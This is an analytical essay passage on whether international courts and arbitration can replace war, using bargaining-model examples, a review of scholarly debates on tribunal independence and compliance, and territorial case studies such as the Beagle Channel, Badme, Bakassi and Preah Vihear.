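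Suppose both governments have told their voters that the whole island is theirs, and each leader would lose support worth 0.25 by signing part of it away. A's leader now needs a share above 0.65 to prefer a deal to war, and B's leader will not let A have more than 0.55. They fight, even though both countries would be better off with a deal that gives A any share between 0.4 and 0.8. Now suppose that if a court draws the line, the political loss falls to 0.05 and each side pays 0.02 in legal costs. Both leaders would now accept any award that gives A between 0.47 and 0.73. The court makes possible a settlement that the governments could not have signed by themselves, and no outsider has to punish either side.

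Allee and Huth tested the argument on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory. Leaders were more likely to choose a court or arbitration over bilateral talks when they most needed an excuse, which was when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public.

The data concern the choice to go to court, not whether states obey the ruling. If the judges give B the whole island, A's leader gets −0.05 by complying and could expect 0.4 from war, so political cover alone does not make A comply. Cover is most useful when the award divides the prize. It also depends on voters believing that the government had to obey, and voters who know that nobody would enforce the ruling may ask why their leaders did not refuse.

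### Free riders, powerful losers and partisan enforcers

If thirty outsiders could punish A and twenty are enough, each may hope that the others will do it. Only the risk of losing the court's protection deters them from holding back, and that risk is small if nobody keeps track of who took part. Johns (2019), in *The design of enforcement*, argues that such collective-action problems drive decisions about whether to enforce international law. A company whose foreign investment a government has seized has a strong reason to sue, because it receives the compensation. But a cleaner environment benefits everyone, so each victim of pollution has a reason to let someone else pay for enforcement.

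In July 2024 the International Court of Justice found Israel's presence in the occupied West Bank and East Jerusalem unlawful and said that all states must avoid supporting it. This was an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question from a UN body rather than deciding a case between two states. TRT World's *Can international law be enforced on Israel?* describes the Hague Group, a coalition of governments, as an effort to enforce such rulings through coordinated national measures. The Hague Group (2025) lists steps that states have taken, including halting arms transfers and suspending purchases from Israeli firms.

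JNS's *Hague Group announces anti-Israel measures, including arms bans on Jerusalem* reports that only 12 of the 30 countries at the group's July 2025 meeting in Bogotá pledged action. In the island example, thirty outsiders would impose a penalty of 0.6 on A, but twelve would impose only 0.24, which is enough to restrain B but not A. The Express Tribune's *40 nations in The Hague propose sanctions on Israel* (2026) reports that forty countries proposed a larger package, including arms embargoes, in March 2026.

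The two governments that hosted the Bogotá meeting had acted before the court gave its opinion. South Africa had sued Israel for genocide in December 2023, and Colombia had broken off relations in May 2024. Their measures may show how strongly they felt about the war, and not that the court persuaded disinterested states to act, as Johns's argument requires. Testing that argument would mean looking for governments that punished a friend, or a state they had no quarrel with, because a court had ruled against it. The United States, Israel's main arms supplier, did not join.

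Powerful states can also punish a court. The International Criminal Court tries individuals rather than settling disputes between states, but it too relies on governments to carry out its decisions. The International Bar Association's *IBA condemns the imposition of US sanctions on additional ICC judges* reported that the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's 18 judges. Outsiders who enforce a ruling against such a state must also expect retaliation, which raises e in the condition above. Others are therefore least willing to punish the states that can defy a ruling with the least harm to themselves.

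### France's nuclear tests

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France wrote to the court that the court had no jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice (1974) recorded that the French government never appointed anyone to represent it. On 22 June 1973 the court ordered France to stop the tests until the case was decided, but France continued testing.

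A year later France gave way. NZHistory's *World Court condemns French nuclear tests* says that mounting international pressure forced it to move the tests underground. France announced that it would hold no more atmospheric tests after the 1974 series, and the International Court of Justice treated its public statements as a binding obligation. In December 1974 the court found that the claims no longer had any object, and its interim order lapsed. The overview of the case in the court's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* explains that the plaintiffs had already achieved their aim.

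France defied an order from the International Court, which had no power to enforce it. Outside pressure eventually produced what the order had demanded, but that pressure began before the lawsuit. *Interim relief in the International Court* (Kos, 1984) traces New Zealand's protests to France back to 1963. In 1971 the governments of the South Pacific Forum declared their concern about France's nuclear tests, and in August 1972 thirteen countries, including Japan, Canada and Peru, introduced a draft resolution at the United Nations against tests that polluted the sea. Greenpeace protest ships delayed the tests by several weeks that year.

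The order may still have added something. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *French Nuclear Tests in the Atmosphere* (1974) describes the protests of 1973 as particularly vigorous. China was also testing in the atmosphere and drew criticism from many of the same governments, but nobody took it to court, and its atmospheric tests continued until 1980. The comparison is weak, since China probably had less to lose from the protesters' anger.

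France also gave up much less than a state that surrenders a province. It had held 19 tests in Algeria between 1960 and 1966, only four of them in the atmosphere. According to Kos, it returned to atmospheric testing in the Pacific for engineering and economic reasons. Moving underground again was expensive and inconvenient, but France kept its bomb. A penalty far below the 0.4 that A would have to face could have been enough.

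Even the Security Council could not have enforced a judgment against France, because France had a veto. The court dropped the case without deciding whether the tests were legal, so other governments never had to choose whether to punish France for defying a final judgment.

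## Whether a cheaper contest is used more often

A tribunal that costs a tenth as much as a war reduces costs only if the parties would otherwise have fought. They would have settled many disputes without fighting, and a hearing that replaces a settlement only adds costs.

### A disagreement too small for war

Suppose A thinks it has a 0.75 chance of winning and B thinks A has a 0.5 chance, whether they fight or go to a tribunal. By the condition for lawsuits, they fail to settle when the gap between their estimates exceeds the joint cost of the contest. The gap is 0.25 and a war would cost them 0.4 in total, so they settle. A will accept any share above 0.55 and B will give up any share below 0.7, so they might agree that A gets 0.6.

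Now suppose they can use a tribunal with enforced verdicts at a joint cost of 0.04. A expects 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73 from a hearing and B expects 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. Both prefer a hearing to a split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and to every other split that the threat of war had made acceptable. Their expectations add up to 1.21, so at least one of them is too optimistic. The hearing leaves them with 0.04 less in total than a settlement would.

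If a tribunal hearing wastes a tenth as much as a war, hearings can be up to ten times as frequent as the wars they replace before the total waste is equal. For example, if each dispute is over an island worth 1, a war wastes 0.4 and a hearing wastes 0.04. If five disputes in a hundred would have ended in war, those wars would waste 2, the same as fifty hearings. This assumes that the tribunal prevents all five wars. If two still happen, they waste 0.8, and the total waste reaches 2 after only thirty hearings. The comparison also counts only the losses that governments care about. If a government ignores some of the harm that war does to civilians, the tribunal could hear more cases and still reduce the total harm.

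The result also depends on how often rivals disagree strongly. Suppose the gap in their estimates is equally likely to take any value from zero to 0.44. Without a tribunal, the one dispute in eleven with a gap above 0.4 would lead to war, while with a tribunal, the ten in eleven with a gap above 0.04 go to a hearing. The average waste per dispute is the same in both cases. If the range extends to 0.6, a third of disputes would lead to war without the tribunal, and the tribunal reduces the average waste from 0.133 to 0.037. If the gap never exceeds 0.4, there would be no wars even without the tribunal, so every hearing adds waste.

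### Strong courts and early settlement

In *Strengthening International Courts and the Early Settlement of Disputes*, Gilligan, Johns and Rosendorff (2010) model bargaining before trial between states with incomplete information about the quality of the legal claims. They vary the strength of the court's jurisdiction (its power to take the case) and enforcement, and find that stronger courts make settlement before trial less likely.

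A simpler example, not from the paper, shows why this can happen. B holds an island and privately knows whether its legal title is good or bad. A would win in court 40 percent of the time against a good title and 80 percent of the time against a bad one. A thinks there is a one in four chance that the title is bad. A verdict for A takes effect only with probability s, which combines the chance that the court takes the case with the chance that B complies. Otherwise B keeps the island. Going to court costs each side 0.02.

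If s is 0.2, A can demand 0.10, which B will accept however good its title is, or 0.18, which B will accept only if its title is bad. The larger demand brings A 0.09 on average, so A asks for 0.10 and they settle. If s is 0.8, the two demands become 0.34 and 0.66, and the larger one brings A 0.39 on average, so A asks for 0.66. B refuses three times in four, and they go to court.

Stronger enforcement increases what the parties can gain or lose from a verdict without changing the cost of a hearing, so it has the same effect as higher stakes in Posner's condition. In the earlier example, where A and B disagreed by 0.25, they would settle if verdicts took effect less than 16 percent of the time.

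Strong courts also lead states to reveal less during bargaining. In the island example, if A learned that B's title was bad, B would have to give up 0.08 more when s is 0.2 and 0.32 more when s is 0.8, so B has four times as much to gain by hiding a bad title at the higher value. Gilligan and colleagues find that strong courts also encourage brinkmanship over valuable assets, and that conflict follows if the court then refuses to intervene. A state that expects the court to intervene may let a crisis go further.

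They propose making international law more precise as its courts become stronger. Suppose clearer rules meant that A would win 50 percent of the time against a good title and 60 percent against a bad one. Even with s at 0.8, A would then do slightly better by asking for 0.42, which B accepts in either case, than by asking for 0.50. But governments sometimes keep a treaty vague because they cannot agree on clearer terms, and then this remedy is unavailable.

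Johns extends the argument in a later book, *Strengthening International Courts*, with case studies of the International Court of Justice and of the 1995 change from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Johns finds that court strength has mixed effects on cooperation. Davis and Morse (2018), in *Protecting Trade by Legalizing Political Disputes*, cite the book for one of the drawbacks, that states are more likely to leave a strong court after losing. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it for supporting rebels there.

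### Arming in the expectation of talks

An institution that reduces the risk of war may also encourage rivals to arm before a crisis, because that risk discourages arming. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) model two sides that secretly decide whether to arm before they negotiate.

In the example from the discussion of mediators, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and a strong side takes the remaining 0.8 from a weak one. Suppose becoming strong costs 0.23. The two sides then make demands at the same time and fight if the demands add up to more than the whole prize. Strong sides demand 0.8 and weak sides demand 0.2, so they fight only if both are strong. Two weak sides split the remaining 0.6 equally, so each ends up with half the prize.

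If the rival arms with probability 0.7, a strong side expects 0.52 and a weak side 0.29, as before. The difference of 0.23 equals the cost of arming, so neither side gains by changing how often it arms. Both sides are strong in 49 percent of disputes (0.7 × 0.7), and these end in war.

Now suppose that the two sides first hold open talks in which they admit how strong they are, and that two strong sides agree on an even split one time in twenty. Arming becomes worth slightly more than it costs, so each side arms more often. The greater chance of meeting a strong rival removes this advantage once each side arms about 74 percent of the time. The talks prevent one in twenty wars between strong sides, but two strong sides meet more often, so the risk of war rises to 52 percent.

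By contrast, the confidential mediator leads fewer sides to arm, because it gets weak sides better terms without giving strong sides more than they expect from war.

| | Chance that each side arms | Risk of war | What the two sides keep after paying for arms and war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 70% | 49% | 0.58 |
| Open talks | 74% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Confidential mediator | 62% | 36% | 0.64 |

Most of the waste comes from weapons. Without talks, the two sides together spend an average of 0.32 on arms and lose 0.10 to war. Preventing every war without reducing arms spending would recover less than a quarter of the waste.

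Meirowitz and colleagues also prove that a mediator who only tries to settle the dispute at hand limits arming as effectively as one whose task includes limiting it, provided neither mediator has its own intelligence or money to offer the parties.

Meirowitz and colleagues prove the result about open talks for intermediate arming costs. In the example, that range runs only from 0.225 to 0.24, so the case against open talks is less general than it sounds. They also assume that arming is secret. Visible weapons might deter a rival, and the paper leaves open whether inspections or spying would lead to more arming or less.

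It is unclear how this applies to tribunals. Meirowitz and colleagues treat the adjudication of territorial disputes as a form of mediation, and they see similarities in WTO cases, where enforcement depends on individual members. But a court with public hearings cannot discourage arming the way a mediator does. Judges who decide by law do make weapons less useful, because they give no weight to military strength. A state can still use weapons to refuse a hearing or defy the verdict, so it has some reason to arm.

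### Claims that would otherwise go unheard

The objection that tribunals replace settlements does not apply to disputes in which one side would otherwise have given up. For instance, B can ignore A's claim if A has a 0.1 chance of winning a war that would cost A 0.2. If A can instead go to a tribunal where it has a 0.6 chance of winning at a cost of 0.02, a hearing with an enforced verdict is worth 0.58 to A, and B has a reason to make an offer. The tribunal may then increase the number of both hearings and settlements.

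The best evidence comes from trade. GATT had no power to enforce its rulings, and a defendant could stop a case from going to a panel of judges or refuse to adopt the panel's ruling. Busch and Reinhardt (2000), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, set out a theory of early settlement in such an institution. Reinhardt (2001), in *Adjudication without Enforcement in GATT Disputes*, observes that defendants nevertheless conceded more before judgment than after it. Reinhardt argues that the plaintiff is more determined before the ruling because the defendant might feel compelled to comply with it. Even a defendant that would ignore the ruling therefore offers more than it would without the threat of one.

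This evidence is consistent with Gilligan and colleagues, who would expect more early settlements under a weak court such as GATT. The WTO is a better test because defendants there can no longer block a case. According to *Deterring Disputes* (Davis 2016), most WTO complaints still end before a ruling, so a stronger court may discourage early settlement but evidently does not eliminate it.

A single ruling can also settle disputes that nobody takes to court. In the 1980s, the United States won a GATT case against Japanese import quotas on twelve farm products, not including rice. "We knew their defense on rice was lost," an American negotiator said. The United States never sued over rice, and Japan lifted its import ban in a later round of trade negotiations. If one hearing makes several others unnecessary, the number of hearings overstates how much a tribunal wastes.

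Another defense of tribunals is that litigation is a lesser evil than war. Davis and Morse extend this to quarrels that never lead to war but continue for years and discourage trade. They find that states are more likely to file cases at the International Court of Justice against important trading partners. Such partners may be unlikely to fight, so these cases probably replace few wars, but they can still be worth the cost. If an open dispute costs two neighbors 0.01 in every future period, and 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 today, the total is worth 0.09 today, more than twice the joint cost of the tribunal.

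Davis and Morse also warn that diplomats who are busy with a court case may stop negotiating, and that judges are sometimes unpredictable.

### Counting the disputes that nobody files

Researchers cannot tell from the number of cases at a court whether the court replaces wars or settlements. They would need a list of all disputes, including those the parties never filed, and a record of how each one ended.

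Davis did something close to this for trade, using annual US government reports on foreign trade barriers from 1995 to 2004. They covered 328 complaints about specific industries in nine trading partners. The United States took 41 of them to the WTO and negotiated over the rest. It made progress on 76 percent of the complaints it filed and 53 percent of those it only negotiated. After matching filed complaints with similar unfiled ones, Davis estimates that filing raised the chance of progress by 28 percentage points.

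If that estimate applies to all 41 filed complaints, the United States made progress on about eleven because it sued, and on about twenty that would have progressed through negotiation anyway. It made no progress on the other ten. Both sides therefore have a point, since the WTO produced results that talks would not have, but also heard many disputes that could have progressed through talks. However, progress can fall short of a full settlement, and the government agency that wrote the reports also conducted the negotiations and lawsuits. The United States is also unusually powerful in direct talks. Davis expects smaller countries to gain more by going to court, but has no comparable data for them.

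Smaller countries may find it harder to bring disputes to a tribunal. Bown (2005) studied why countries stayed out of formal WTO cases that affected their exports between 1995 and 2000. The value of the exports, a country's legal resources and its ability to retaliate all mattered. A tribunal can therefore be too expensive for a small country even when it is cheap for a large one, so the filed cases are not a representative sample of disputes.

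WTO members filed fewer complaints over time between 1995 and 2015. The accumulation of past cases made new ones less likely under the WTO, but not under GATT. Davis takes this as a sign that the stronger system deters violations. It could also mean that governments had come to expect less from winning.

The 287 complaints that the United States only negotiated could still have become WTO cases, and that possibility may have helped the talks. Even a complete list of recent disputes would therefore not be enough to measure a court's whole effect, which requires comparing disputes that could have gone to the court with similar ones that could not. Davis and Morse report that states filed cases at the International Court over 18 of the 82 territorial disputes between 1960 and 2000. Some of the other 64 involved states that had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so researchers could compare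 wars, settlements and military spending in those disputes with the ones the court could have heard. But governments choose whether to accept jurisdiction, and those that do may already be the least likely to fight.

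## The sceptics' case and the record of verdicts between states

If the governments that accept a court's jurisdiction are the least likely to fight, courts may look successful only because the dangerous disputes never reach them. Sceptics have made this objection since the 1930s, when states that wanted war ended hopes that courts could replace it.

### Courts and the status quo

The British historian E. H. Carr argued in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) that judges can only apply existing law, which mostly reflects who was strong when it was written. Serious quarrels usually arise because one state wants the law changed. Germany in the 1930s, for example, wanted to be rid of the Treaty of Versailles rather than dispute its meaning, and a tribunal applying the treaty would have had to rule against it. Citizens who dislike a law can ask their legislature to change it, but states have no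 common legislature, so Carr expected them to settle such quarrels by bargaining from strength or by fighting.

The costly-lottery model can express this as a gap between r, A's chance of winning in court, and p, its chance of winning a war. Suppose a border treaty dates from a time when both were 0.3. With the war and tribunal costs from the earlier examples, A will accept any tribunal that gives it at least a 12 percent chance. If A's army then grows until p is 0.6, A will accept only a tribunal that gives it at least a 42 percent chance. But r is still 0.3 because the treaty has not changed, so A rejects the court just when its army has become more dangerous.

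Hans Morgenthau, a German-born lawyer who became a theorist of power politics, made a related distinction between disputes and tensions in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). Disputes are disagreements that the parties can state as legal claims, while tensions are struggles over power that neither side puts in legal terms. States may take a dispute to court if no tension lies behind it, but if a quarrel over a small island stands for a struggle over who dominates a region, neither side will let judges decide it.

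The record between the world wars fits this view. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled that eastern Greenland belonged to Denmark, and Norway gave up its claim within days. But the two countries were not about to fight over it, and the court settled none of the quarrels that led to the Second World War.

Morgenthau accepted that states obey most international law most of the time. He attributed this to shared interests and the balance of power, so a high rate of compliance with verdicts would not have changed his mind.

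### Arbitrators who want to be hired again

Eric Posner and John Yoo make a narrower sceptical case in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005). They accept that tribunals can help states that want to cooperate but disagree about a fact or the meaning of a treaty.

One of their examples is the Chamizal tract, on the U.S.-Mexico border. Under the two countries' treaties, the border moved with the Rio Grande if the river shifted gradually, but stayed where it was if the river suddenly changed course. After a flood in 1864, nobody had good records of where the river had been. Each government also had a reason to withhold any evidence that favored the other. A neutral panel could hear both sides' experts and demand their records.

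In this account, a loser obeys if it would lose less by obeying than it expects to gain from using tribunals in future. That is a weak incentive when the stakes are high. Suppose A could get 0.4 by fighting, discounts the future as in the earlier examples, and expects to need a tribunal once in ten periods. Each of those future cases would have to be worth about 0.44 to A for it to obey.

Posner and Yoo conclude that tribunals work only when the judgment falls within the "win set", their name for the bargaining range. They argue that an arbitrator has a reason to stay within it because neither state will rehire an arbitrator whose award it found unacceptable. Permanent judges don't need to be rehired, so they can follow their own ideals or favor states that are not parties to the case.

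If the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.8, an arbitrator who aims to give A 0.6 can miss by up to 0.2 in either direction without giving either side a reason to fight. If a permanent court's awards to A were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only two in five would fall within the range. Posner and Yoo argue that independent courts work within a country because the executive enforces their judgments and the legislature can correct their mistakes.

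To test this, they gave each tribunal one point for each of five signs of independence:

- It can hear a case against a state that has not consented to that particular case.
- The parties have no right to a judge of their own nationality.
- The judges form a permanent body.
- The judges' terms last longer than a single dispute.
- Other states may intervene.

Arbitration scores 0 and the WTO's Appellate Body scores 5. The International Court of Justice scores 4 when it relies on a state's general acceptance of its jurisdiction, and 2 otherwise.

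States appear to comply with most arbitration awards. Posner and Yoo counted 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 in a survey by the legal scholar A. M. Stuyt. Borders were the most common subject, with 90 cases. Stuyt recorded compliance information for 220 of the cases, and the parties complied in 206, or 94 percent. But defiance may be harder to document than compliance. If the parties defied every award for which Stuyt gives no information, the compliance rate would be only 44 percent.

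For the International Court, Posner and Yoo used data that Ginsburg and McAdams had collected on 92 disputes between 1947 and 2003.

| How the case reached the court | Complied | Did not comply | No information | Compliance where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states agreed to submit the dispute | 12 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| A clause in an earlier treaty | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| General acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

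Compliance falls as the court depends less on the parties' consent to the particular case. But the table covers few cases and lacks compliance data for more than half of the disputes. If two of the six defiant states in the last row had complied, that row's compliance rate would be 60 percent, the same as for treaty clauses.

Posner and Yoo argue that no evidence shows independent tribunals to be more effective and, more strongly, that independence makes them less effective. The stronger claim requires them to set aside some successful independent courts. They exclude the European Union's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights because Europe has a political community that other regions lack. They discount the WTO because, in their view, it has done no better than the panels of its predecessor, GATT.

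Posner and Yoo warned in the abstract of an earlier draft of *A Theory of International Adjudication* that selection effects and other problems "render a firm conclusion impossible". The published abstract omits this warning, although the article still describes its measures as highly imperfect.

### Definitions, measures and missing courts

Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that Posner and Yoo are attacking a position nobody holds. Independence was only one of thirteen items on Helfer and Slaughter's earlier checklist for an effective court.

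They also object to measuring effectiveness by compliance. A treaty that only requires what its members already do will have nearly perfect compliance and change nothing. Suppose one court rules in twenty cases, and nineteen losers comply but would have done the same without a ruling. Its compliance rate is 95 percent, but it has had no effect. If another court rules in twenty cases where no loser would otherwise have given way, and ten obey, its rate is 50 percent, but it has changed ten outcomes.

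Researchers may also disagree about whether a state has complied. Helfer and Slaughter cite Colter Paulson's study of fourteen International Court cases since 1987, which found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in five. Three of the five states that had signed a special agreement to go to court complied only in part. Consent to the particular case therefore made no visible difference to compliance in Paulson's data.

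The choice of tribunals and dates matters too. Posner and Yoo left out fifteen international courts, all of them independent by Posner and Yoo's own scale. By 2002, international tribunals had heard 18,277 cases, more than 80 percent of them in the previous thirteen years. Arbitration between states had meanwhile become rarer, falling from 165 cases between 1900 and 1930 to about 50 between 1930 and 1990. Helfer and Slaughter ask why rational states would keep creating independent courts and taking more cases to them if those courts served them badly.

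In trade disputes, Posner and Yoo report full compliance with 54 percent of GATT rulings from 1980 to 1994 and 73 percent of WTO rulings, a difference they treat as statistically insignificant. Over GATT's whole history, the rate was only 42 percent. Helfer and Slaughter suspect Posner and Yoo of choosing the period that suited their argument.

Helfer and Slaughter also question two of the cases that Posner and Yoo use to explain success. The European Court of Human Rights then covered 45 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan, a very broad political community. Posner and Yoo present the tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States after 1979 as a model of dependent arbitration, but it could pay American winners from Iranian money that a foreign bank held for that purpose, so Iran's willingness to comply hardly mattered.

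Helfer and Slaughter argue that a tribunal's success is better explained by whether private parties can bring cases. Individuals and companies do not worry about offending a foreign government, and they press their own governments to obey rulings. In Posner and Yoo's data, the tribunals rated low in effectiveness hear only disputes between states, while the two European courts, which private parties can use, are rated highly effective.

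Later events have helped the sceptics' case. The United States, complaining that judges on the WTO's appeals body had exceeded their powers, blocked new appointments until the body lost its quorum in December 2019. Russia left the European human rights system in 2022, after invading Ukraine. As Posner and Yoo predicted, powerful states abandoned or disabled independent courts whose rulings they disliked. But the WTO's appeals body had worked for more than twenty years before it lost its quorum.

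Much of this evidence concerns trade and human rights. Helfer and Slaughter argue that states create independent courts to make their promises in multilateral agreements credible. A fight between two neighbors over one province is different because it involves only two states and no private litigant can sue for the province.

Born (2012) argues that commentators on both sides overlook tribunals whose decisions are enforceable. For example, a company that wins an arbitration against a government can often ask national courts to seize some of the government's commercial property abroad. But national courts cannot make a state hand over territory.

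### Which disputes reach a tribunal

Research on disputes over land, rivers and the sea is more relevant to war. *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), by the political scientists Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel, found that states were more likely to carry out agreements when an international institution had settled the matter with a binding decision. Gent and Shannon's *The Effectiveness of International Arbitration and Adjudication* (2010) found that arbitration and adjudication ended such disputes more often than other peaceful methods did.

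However, Gent and Shannon (2011) point out in *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management* that states rarely choose binding methods. Governments may submit mainly the disputes they could lose without much harm, which could explain the high success rate even if the tribunal contributed nothing.

Suppose losing states comply only when they would gain nothing by fighting, whatever the judges decide. Suppose also that losers would gain nothing by fighting in 86 percent of the disputes that both parties willingly submit, and in 40 percent of those in which one state sues another against its will. These assumptions would exactly reproduce the first and last rows of Posner and Yoo's table, even though neither the court nor its independence would affect compliance.

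Selection can also give a better court a lower compliance rate. Suppose that in 100 disputes, 90 losers would obey a ruling and 10 would defy it. A weak court that hears all 100 has a compliance rate of 90 percent. A stronger court's verdicts might be predictable enough that the parties settle 80 of the disputes in which the loser would obey. The court would then hear 20 cases, and the loser would defy the ruling in 10 of them. Its compliance rate would be 50 percent, although the number of defiant states is the same and there are 80 fewer hearings to pay for. Posner and Yoo acknowledge both kinds of selection.

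Gent and Shannon (2014), in *Bargaining power and the arbitration and adjudication of territorial claims*, come closer to explaining which verdicts losers obey. They model going to a tribunal as part of bargaining under the threat of war. In the model, tribunals can help prevent bargaining from breaking down, but states use and obey them only when they expect the ruling to reflect the balance of power. Rulings on territorial claims fit this prediction, since states are less likely to comply when the stronger side has to make the larger concessions. This matches the compliance condition, under which A, with the better army, needs a penalty of 0.4 to comply and B needs only 0.2.

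The finding weakens the case for courts as a substitute for war. If states obey only rulings that reflect their relative strength, they could in principle have agreed on similar terms without a court. Average compliance rates also cannot show why a particular loser obeyed. Four verdicts in disputes where the parties had fought or were ready to fight provide a more direct test.

### The Beagle Channel

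Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, at the southern tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration by five judges from the International Court, with the British Crown as the formal arbitrator under an old treaty. In 1977 the Crown announced the award, which gave all three islands to Chile. Argentina declared it void in January 1978.

The islands were worth little, but whoever owned them could claim a large area of sea, and Argentina feared that Chile would become an Atlantic power. In Morgenthau's terms, the legal dispute stood for a tension over power between the two states.

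Argentina had the larger armed forces. Chile, under the dictator Augusto Pinochet, had few friends abroad, and Peru and Bolivia had old grievances against it. Nobody had promised to punish Argentina for defying the award, so the main thing that could restrain it was the damage it would suffer in a war. In December 1978 the Argentine junta ordered an invasion. Bad weather delayed the landing, and the junta then accepted mediation by Pope John Paul II.

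In 1980 the pope proposed leaving the islands to Chile and most of the disputed sea to Argentina. Chile accepted, but Argentina's junta did not. The junta lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and an elected government replaced it the following year. The new president, Raúl Alfonsín, put similar terms to a referendum, and about four in five voters approved. The two countries signed a treaty in November 1984.

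The mediator succeeded where the arbitrators had failed partly because he could trade maritime rights for the islands, while they could only decide who had the better legal claim. Their award still mattered, since Chile kept every island it had won. But the settlement also needed a change of government and a referendum that gave the new leaders political cover.

### Eritrea and Ethiopia

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought from 1998 to 2000 in a war that began around the village of Badme and killed tens of thousands of people. In the peace agreement, they promised to accept the decision of a boundary commission as final and binding. Each side appointed two of the five commissioners. In April 2002 the commission drew a border that put Badme in Eritrea.

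Ethiopia refused to give up the village of Badme, and in 2003 its prime minister, Meles Zenawi, asked the UN Security Council for a different procedure. Ethiopian troops already held the village, so Ethiopia could defy the ruling without attacking anybody. Eritrea would have had to start a war to enforce the ruling, and the Ethiopian army had advanced deep into Eritrea in 2000.

Outside governments had helped negotiate the peace, but none punished Ethiopia severely. The United States valued Ethiopia as a partner against Islamist militants in Somalia, and foreign aid continued. In 2009 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Eritrea, which had won Badme, for supporting Somali armed groups and for a separate border conflict with Djibouti.

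In 2018 a new Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, accepted the 2002 ruling, which had awarded Badme to Eritrea, and made peace. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for this. But Eritrea did not recover the village until late 2020, when its troops took it by force while fighting on Abiy's side in a civil war in the Tigray region.

### Bakassi

The Bakassi peninsula lies between Nigeria and Cameroon, beside waters that may contain oil. Most of its inhabitants considered themselves Nigerian. Nigerian troops occupied much of it in the 1990s and clashed with Cameroonian forces. Cameroon sued at the International Court of Justice in 1994, relying on both countries' general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Nigeria objected that the court had no power to hear the case. In October 2002 the court awarded the peninsula to Cameroon, largely on the basis of a 1913 treaty between Britain and Germany.

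Nigeria could probably have kept Bakassi by doing nothing, as Ethiopia had kept Badme. It had a much larger population and army than Cameroon, and its troops were already in place. It missed an early deadline to withdraw them but did so in 2006. The Nigerian Senate called the transfer illegal, but the government completed it in 2008.

Nigeria probably faced stronger outside pressure than Ethiopia had. Before the ruling, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had persuaded the presidents of Nigeria and Cameroon to promise to respect it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany witnessed the 2006 agreement on the withdrawal. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had also spent years seeking debt relief, and in 2005 creditors including Britain, France and Germany agreed to cancel about $18 billion. It is unclear how much the debt talks influenced the decision on Bakassi, but Nigeria stood to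 lose more than the peninsula was worth if these governments turned against it.

The verdict also gave Nigeria some of what it wanted, despite the loss of the peninsula. For part of the sea boundary, the court used a line at equal distance from the two coasts instead of the line Cameroon had proposed.

### Preah Vihear

Preah Vihear is an ancient clifftop temple on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. Thai forces occupied it after Cambodia became independent from France, and Cambodia sued in 1959. Thailand challenged the court's jurisdiction and lost. In 1962 the court ruled that the temple was in Cambodia, mainly because Thailand had long accepted a French map that showed it there.

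Thailand protested but withdrew within weeks. It was stronger than Cambodia, but the ruined temple had little military or economic value. Thailand also depended on the United States, which had sent troops there that spring because of the war in neighboring Laos. A border war with Cambodia would have been an expensive distraction.

The ruling did not draw the border around the temple. After UNESCO listed the temple as a World Heritage site in 2008, Thai and Cambodian troops clashed repeatedly. Thailand had let its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction expire in 1960, so Cambodia could ask the court only to interpret the earlier ruling. In 2013 the court explained that the ruling gave Cambodia the whole promontory on which the temple stands, but it did not decide who owned the neighboring hill of Phnom Trap.

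In June 2025, after a Cambodian soldier died in a border skirmish, Cambodia asked the court to rule on four other disputed places. Thailand refused to take part and insisted on bilateral talks. In July the two armies fought for five days at several places along the border, including Phnom Trap. Dozens of people died, and hundreds of thousands left their homes.

President Trump told both governments that the United States would not make trade deals with them while they were fighting, and they agreed to a ceasefire two days later. The threat raised the cost of war for both sides, regardless of how the court had ruled on the territory, but it did not settle where the border was. Fighting resumed in December 2025 and lasted almost three weeks, until a new ceasefire on December 27.

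### What the losers had to lose

| | What the loser could gain by force | Penalty for defiance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle Channel, 1977 | Argentina might seize the islands and the surrounding sea | None beyond the cost of war with Chile | Defied; settled on different terms in 1984 |
| Eritrea and Ethiopia, 2002 | Ethiopia could keep Badme just by staying | Criticism, but little else | Defied; Ethiopia accepted in 2018 |
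| Bakassi, 2002 | Nigeria could probably keep the peninsula | Possible loss of Western goodwill and aid | Obeyed by 2008 |
| Preah Vihear, 1962 | Thailand could keep a temple of little material value | Trouble with its American protector | Obeyed, but the border remained in dispute |

These cases go against Posner and Yoo's view that dependent tribunals do better. Argentina and Ethiopia defied ad hoc panels that they had agreed to set up, while Nigeria and Thailand obeyed a permanent court whose jurisdiction they had disputed. In the Chamizal case too, the United States rejected the panel's 1911 award because it thought the arbitrators had disobeyed their instructions, and it settled the matter with Mexico only in the 1960s. The sample is far too small to show that independence helps, but joint control of a tribunal clearly does not guarantee an award that both sides will accept.

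The stakes and the penalty for defiance explain the outcomes better. Thailand lost little, Nigeria had outside relationships to protect, and nobody imposed a large penalty on Argentina or Ethiopia. But this explanation was made after the fact. If Nigeria had defied the Bakassi verdict, it would have been just as easy to explain that by pointing to its army.

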